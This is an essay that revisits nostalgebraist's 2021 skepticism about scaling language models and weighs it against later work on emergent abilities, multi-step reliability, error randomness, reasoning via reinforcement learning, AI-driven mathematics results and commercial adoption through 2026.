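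Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the internals of models at the point in training where performance jumped. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, ten training runs per size, and simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. In a given run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved snapshots. The timing varied from run to run, but the rise came earlier on average in larger models.

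The jump came when the model learned a useful attention pattern, which is the set of earlier tokens it draws on to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 attention heads (the components that select these tokens) from the snapshot after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the ability without further training.

That is good evidence that some abilities appear suddenly, but they are very basic abilities, and all ten runs learned the repetition task at 160 million parameters, not far above the smallest GPT-2. Nostalgebraist thought most of the important progress had happened by about that size. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers nine larger models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned skills in a consistent order, with simple skills before the more complex ones that combine them.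 A model that must learn the component skills first can gain the combined skill late and quickly, which fits Michaud's account better than uniform improvement in all skills.

### Small gains over many steps

In the comments under the post, janus argued that even if nostalgebraist was right that scale only makes models more reliable, this could still suddenly change what people can do with them. Many tasks are close to all-or-nothing, since a person who can't do them well enough basically can't do them at all. janus's main example was a procedure for getting better results from a model than it gives by itself. Such a procedure may fail completely with one model because it makes too many mistakes, then work with the next. Other tasks take many steps, and a serious enough mistake at any step ruins the result.

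If each step succeeds with probability p, a 100-step task succeeds with probability p^100. The table's last column gives the number of steps at which the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to one half.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |

janus added that a user can often work around occasional errors but not frequent ones, which widens the gap further. In experiments with collaborators, larger models had been dramatically better at solving math problems in several steps, while their accuracy in a single step rose more gradually.

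Nostalgebraist had not thought of this argument and mostly accepted it. He asked why the quality of ordinary text then improves so smoothly, since writing a text also takes many steps. He answered that a slightly odd word doesn't ruin a text, and that even small models choose an acceptable next word nearly every time. The argument matters when scale moves a task's success rate per step through the range in the table. He agreed that this must happen at some point for any task with many steps. He also suggested that the argument might explain the jump in arithmetic, if the model works through a sum in stages inside its layers.

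janus's formula is the same one Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain emergence away. Whether the jump is a mirage depends on what a partly correct result is worth. Four correct digits out of five show that a model has learned something about addition, but they are not much use on an invoice.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs almost no intelligence. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even though they had no new knowledge or skill to apply. This is almost pure de-noising, and it made a large practical difference.

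However, the errors did not follow the simple formula, because accuracy per turn fell as the test went on. The best model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. The model's own mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the earlier turns, later accuracy dropped, even for larger models, though not for models trained to think before answering. In a harder version, with all the additions in one turn, the models that answered directly could not complete more than six steps, while GPT-5 with thinking completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

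METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures something similar on real software tasks. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In 2025 METR found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

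The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human would explain METR's results fairly well. If so, a model that completes 50% of eight-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about two and a half hours and 99% of tasks lasting seven minutes. Halving the failure rate would double these lengths, so a steady decline in the failure rate would be enough to produce the growth METR observed. Sinha's results suggest that the assumption fits poorly for models that answer directly and better for those that think first. Nostalgebraist may therefore have been right that scale mostly reduces errors, but underestimated what models could do with fewer errors.

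### Falling just as hard

Nostalgebraist thought larger models go longer without a blunder, but when they fail, "they fall exactly as hard". His example was the GPT-3 text about Dumbledore, which begins by copying the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film nearly word for word. The plot summary soon turns into fan fiction, in which Snape accidentally breaks his own neck, and the text ends as a cheerful film review. He admitted he had to look through many unobjectionable samples to find it.

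Nostalgebraist compared scaling to a Fourier series, which adds up smooth waves to imitate a square wave. Adding more waves improves the fit almost everywhere and narrows the overshoot next to each jump, but the overshoot's height stays at about 9% of the jump's. Similarly, he expected larger models to blunder less often, but he didn't expect the remaining blunders to be any more sensible.

His forecast that GPT-4 would still revive Dumbledore was about contradictions within one text, where the death is still in the model's input when it writes the return. The forecast was safe, because one bad story would confirm it no matter how many good ones GPT-4 wrote. It was also probably right, since models newer than GPT-4 lost track of a single running total in Sinha's test when they answered directly. His claim that the failures would stay just as senseless was riskier.

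Two students can both score 50% on a math test, one because she never learned half the material, the other because he knows all of it but fails at random. People usually fail for the first kind of reason. Nostalgebraist thought language models fail at random, or because of how a question is worded, or because after one mistake they continue as someone who makes such mistakes would.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how random the errors of newer models are. They asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

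error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if its wrong answers are scattered. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Across science questions and programming tasks, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Even on a single question, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

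In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions at every difficulty level. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic as models grew. On the hardest questions, the share of random errors stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Nostalgebraist's view fits the hard questions better than the easy ones.

But a random error isn't necessarily absurd. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time scores as highly incoherent whether those answers are plausible or nonsense. On a multiple-choice question, no answer can be as bad as the end of the Harry Potter text. Hägele and colleagues' finding that scale doesn't reliably make errors less random is therefore only part of what nostalgebraist claimed.

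The effect of earlier mistakes in Sinha's experiment comes closer to what Nostalgebraist meant by falling. A model that continues a text with errors in it tends to produce more errors, like the character in his math test, and this happened with larger models too. It did not happen with the Qwen3 models when thinking was switched on, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong totals as after a correct one. That improvement came from a different kind of training, not from scale.

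## Forecasts about reasoning and usefulness, from GPT-4 to 2026

Nostalgebraist's boldest forecasts were about reasoning. Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-2 was not, that they would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". The essay gives few reasons for these forecasts. Nostalgebraist gave more in the comments, when janus brought up Codex, an OpenAI model that could write working computer code, and asked why its reasoning didn't count.

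### A babbler without a critic

Nostalgebraist answered by describing how he thinks. Part of his mind, which he called the babbler, works much like GPT. It produces an inner monologue that sounds like him and has his usual confidence, but doesn't express an idea he already has. A second part, the critic, then checks whether the monologue makes sense, whether it proves too much and whether there are counterexamples. The critic rejects most of these monologues, and the babbler produces another. He often chose words this way when writing, and did mathematics similarly, using mental images as well as sentences.

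He thought GPT had only the babbler. An argument has to run for a while before anyone can tell whether it is any good. A person can then throw away the whole draft, but for GPT "there's no going back", because everything it has written is part of the input for its next token. He compared GPT to the game-playing program AlphaZero with only its quick judgments of a position, and without its slower search through possible moves.

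In principle, a good enough language model would have to learn the whole procedure internally. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons for doubting that transformers would do so soon. One, which he considered weak evidence, was that the brain seems to use its babbler inside a larger system. If a babbler could reason by itself, the brain would probably have relied on the babbler alone.

His other reason was what he called compressed memorization. Early in training, a transformer learns regularities such as English syntax, which let it store a vast number of passages in compressed form without understanding them. Similarly, someone who can't follow an advanced geometry text can still shrink the file with a compression program. When the model runs, it blends the stored passages that resemble its input. Superficial features tend to cancel out while deeper ones add up, so the result can look like reasoning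 that the model can't do. He thought search and recursion were a poor fit for a transformer's layers, so storing more examples of reasoning would remain easier than learning to reason, and the weakness could stay hidden for a long time.

janus agreed that the crux was how far compressed memorization could go before it began to show cracks, but expected it to go much further. In conversation janus could reason towards a goal with little planning, and some of GPT-3's single attempts looked just as much like real reasoning. janus had also mentioned an exception that neither of them pursued: GPT can't go back on its mistakes "unless the prompt introduces a mechanism for doing so".

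### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as tests of scale

Nostalgebraist's next doubt was about the supply of text. In *chinchilla's wild implications*, which nostalgebraist posted on 31 July 2022, he worked through a formula that DeepMind had fitted to the loss of models with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and the constant estimates the intrinsic entropy. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the first term is about 0.05 and the second about 0.25. Making Gopher infinitely large would have lowered the loss by only about 0.05, and he worried that developers were running out of the text needed to reduce the second term. In a comment that month, he said that limited data made general intelligence from language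 models less likely, and that most people overestimated large generative models. Gwern had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May, writing that GPT-3's results now looked disappointing, but only because everyone took it for granted that further scaling would beat them.

GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, is the closest thing to a test of scale itself. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimates that it has 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's size but compares it with GPT-3.5 on exams written for people.

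| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| GRE verbal (130 to 170) | 154 | 169 |
| GRE quantitative (130 to 170) | 147 | 163 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AMC 12 math contest (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |
| AMC 10 math contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 260 | 392 |

Later tuning explains very little of this. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text, and 74.0% after OpenAI tuned it with human feedback. Size may not explain all of the rest, since OpenAI also included math training problems in the pretraining data.

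The scores are still hard to reconcile with the claim that scale adds nothing to a model's intelligence. On the quantitative GRE, GPT-4 raised the score from about the 25th percentile of human test-takers to the 80th. The forecast that models would be relatively weak at reasoning held up better. GPT-4 was at the 99th percentile on the verbal GRE but below the 5th on Codeforces, and it scored lower on the AMC 10 than the 37.5 points a blank answer sheet earns.

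GPT-4 also showed signs of memorization. When the engineer Horace He tried it on easy Codeforces problems, it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Steve Newman's *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023) gave an account similar to nostalgebraist's. Newman argued that people overestimated GPT-4 because of its superhuman stock of facts and patterns and its polished prose, though he found it highly capable at many useful tasks.

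OpenAI scaled up again in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, then its largest model, which did not write out long working before answering. Compared with the earlier GPT-4o, its score rose from 38.2% to 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall; from 53.6% to 71.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and from 9.3% to 36.7% on the AIME, a hard math contest for high-school students. So reasoning improved a lot with scale. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87.3% on the AIME. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API that July. If scale had been the only way to improve models, the forecast that "little will come of it" might have looked reasonable in 2025.

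### Teaching a model to take things back

o3-mini owed its lead to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward, r, of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

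advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Solutions in which the model stops, tests a step and starts over reach the right answer more often, so training makes these habits more common without anyone having to show the model how to check its work. The faulty step remains in the text, but the model can write "wait" and try something else, and the later tokens follow the correction. Janus had allowed for roughly this mechanism.

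DeepSeek applied the recipe to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions became much longer.

Ordinary text prediction had already taught at least one model to check its work somewhat. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two models with 3 billion parameters the same training on a number puzzle. Qwen, which already verified steps and backtracked now and then, improved far more than Llama, which rarely did either. Llama caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of this behavior, even when the solutions in those examples were wrong.

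If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. That raises the question of whether this training can produce solutions the model could never have found before. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by comparing success in one try with success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

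pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem on 10% of tries and another on 1% before training. After training, it solves the first on 90% of tries and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the old model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the new model can solve only the first.

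Yue and colleagues found this pattern across math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries. Training had made good solutions more likely but less varied, which is very close to what nostalgebraist had called de-noising.

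The replies were partly about the length of training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. On some kinds of puzzle, the starting model failed however many tries it had, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. The narrowing Yue reported reappeared on some math problems that the starting model already handled well.

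Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, because a model given hundreds of tries can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME at every number of tries they tested. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the original models' rare successes by hand and found correct reasoning among them, so luck can't fully explain the result Yue's group reported.

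Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their comparison makes the original model look more useful than it is. One good solution in 256 doesn't help much if you can't tell which one it is. In nostalgebraist's terms, counting a single success in many tries measures a babbler paired with a critic that already has the correct answers. Reinforcement learning uses those answers during training and produces a model that needs them much less.

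It is debatable how much credit nostalgebraist deserves for this, since his diagnosis was good but the forecast he drew from it was wrong. He identified the missing part in 2021, three years before o1, and he expected it to come from something other than a larger network trained to predict text. The training loop, with its external checker, fits that expectation. But after training, the same transformer produces both the draft and the criticism, one token at a time. He had doubted that transformers could do this well because he assumed the whole procedure had to fit inside the layers, and he did not consider that the model could write out the steps as text. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work* (2023) made a better guess about the critic, arguing that a model only has to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it to improve itself, and that GPT-4 already seemed to be.

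### Open problems in mathematics

The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with "little will come of it". In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Counterexamples, which a model might find by trying enough cases, made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade.

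One of the largest results concerns matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an OpenAI model proved it is exactly 9/4. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have re-proved it. The proof that no method can do better followed on 24 November, along with a formalization of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean has also checked several of the year's other major proofs.

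Compressed memorization is a poor explanation for this proof. A model that blended what mathematicians had written about the exponent would have leaned towards 2. The model may have assembled the proof from techniques it had stored, as human mathematicians also do. But nostalgebraist used compressed memorization to explain why models would seem to reason better than they actually did, and a proof that passes Lean is more than apparent reasoning.

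Nostalgebraist's 2021 forecasts were about larger language models, and these results also needed reinforcement learning, so they don't disprove his claim that scale adds no new kind of intelligence. They do count against his prediction that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning, because he didn't limit that prediction to gains from scale. He also allowed that language models might become sub-systems in an AGI, and a prover that works with a checking program is a modest step in that direction.

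### Good at proofs, poor at blog posts

None of nostalgebraist's LessWrong posts up to April 2025 is a retrospective on the essay. The closest is a question he posted on 9 March, *when will LLMs become human-level bloggers* (nostalgebraist, 2025). AI companies were predicting systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners within two or three years, so he asked when models would write posts that people wanted to read. LessWrong's moderators usually removed text written by models because it wasn't good enough.

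He found this strange, because blogging should be easy for a language model. Posts are short, readers forgive errors if the ideas are interesting, and the training data contains more blog posts than anyone could read. He granted that the models had "seriously impressive math and coding chops". But if good blogging required more reasoning, he doubted that models would pick up that kind of reasoning "for free" from reinforcement learning on math and coding puzzles.

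One commenter answered that writing a good post depends on finding something out first, and that models had no findings to report. Another already preferred models' answers to many LessWrong summaries, and suspected that "worth reading" would come to mean whatever a reader couldn't easily get from a model. A third, who considered the average human blog post terrible, predicted that models would blog at a human level in one to two years.

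In 2021 nostalgebraist expected language models' abstract reasoning to lag behind their other abilities. By 2025 he was describing models that were strong at math and code but weak at writing anything interesting. Part of the reason is that a program can check a proof or run code but can't tell whether an essay is worth reading.

### What people used the models for

His most specific forecast about usefulness came in December 2022, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In a Tumblr post, *gpt-4 prediction*, he declined to predict particular abilities. He had considered betting that GPT-4 wouldn't understand Morse code, but decided that neither outcome would tell him anything about the model. His "real" prediction was that GPT-4 "won't be very useful, and won't see much practical use". He expected businesses to use it roughly as much as GPT-3 and for roughly the same things, mostly marketing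 copy and some help with coding.

His prediction was meant to hold for at least a year after the commercial release. He would count it as wrong if businesses were getting something fundamentally new, such as publishable novels or all the work of a typical junior software developer, and several industries were changing as a result. He would also count it as wrong in spirit if price were the only thing preventing such uses. He noted that OpenAI expected its revenue to grow dramatically in 2023 and especially in 2024, and said that, barring a few unusual cases, either that projection or his prediction would come true, but not both.

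His reasoning was mostly about how people would sell and use the models. He argued that nobody knew what language models were for, and that OpenAI left its customers to work it out. He compared this to a company selling nuclear fission through a control panel with thousands of unlabelled knobs. In his view, tuning a model to behave like a helpful assistant only hid the problem, because the model would improvise an answer even when someone asked what it could do. He expected that an employee at an ordinary company would try it, find that it didn't work in any familiar sense, and use something else.

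He was wrong by his own revenue test. Reuters had reported that month that OpenAI expected $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. According to documents seen by the *New York Times*, ChatGPT alone brought in about $700 million in 2023, and the company expected $3.7 billion in total for 2024. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* (Ma, 2025) relates that by November 2025 the company's chief executive was saying revenue was well above $13 billion a year. The assistant interface that nostalgebraist had dismissed as a façade brought in most of the early money. He had again underestimated the models' practical appeal, as he had already admitted doing with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

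His forecast about the kind of use held up better. A year after GPT-4's release, nobody was buying publishable novels from it, and it could not do a junior developer's job. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) tested models on real software problems, and the best one fixed 1.96% of them. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-4 "sort of like a brainstorming partner". Altman said it could sometimes help with longer tasks by breaking them into steps, but this worked "not very often".

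The change came later, and software developers saw it first. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had felt like an inflection point. They were only incrementally better than their predecessors, yet many much harder coding problems suddenly became feasible, as janus had said could happen with small gains in reliability. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI. Agents often finished day-long software tasks, and the models came close to doing the work of a junior developer, though well after the year he had predicted.

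AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A 30% increase is still large for a whole line of work, and "highly impactful, but banal" describes it well, much better than it describes the mathematics.
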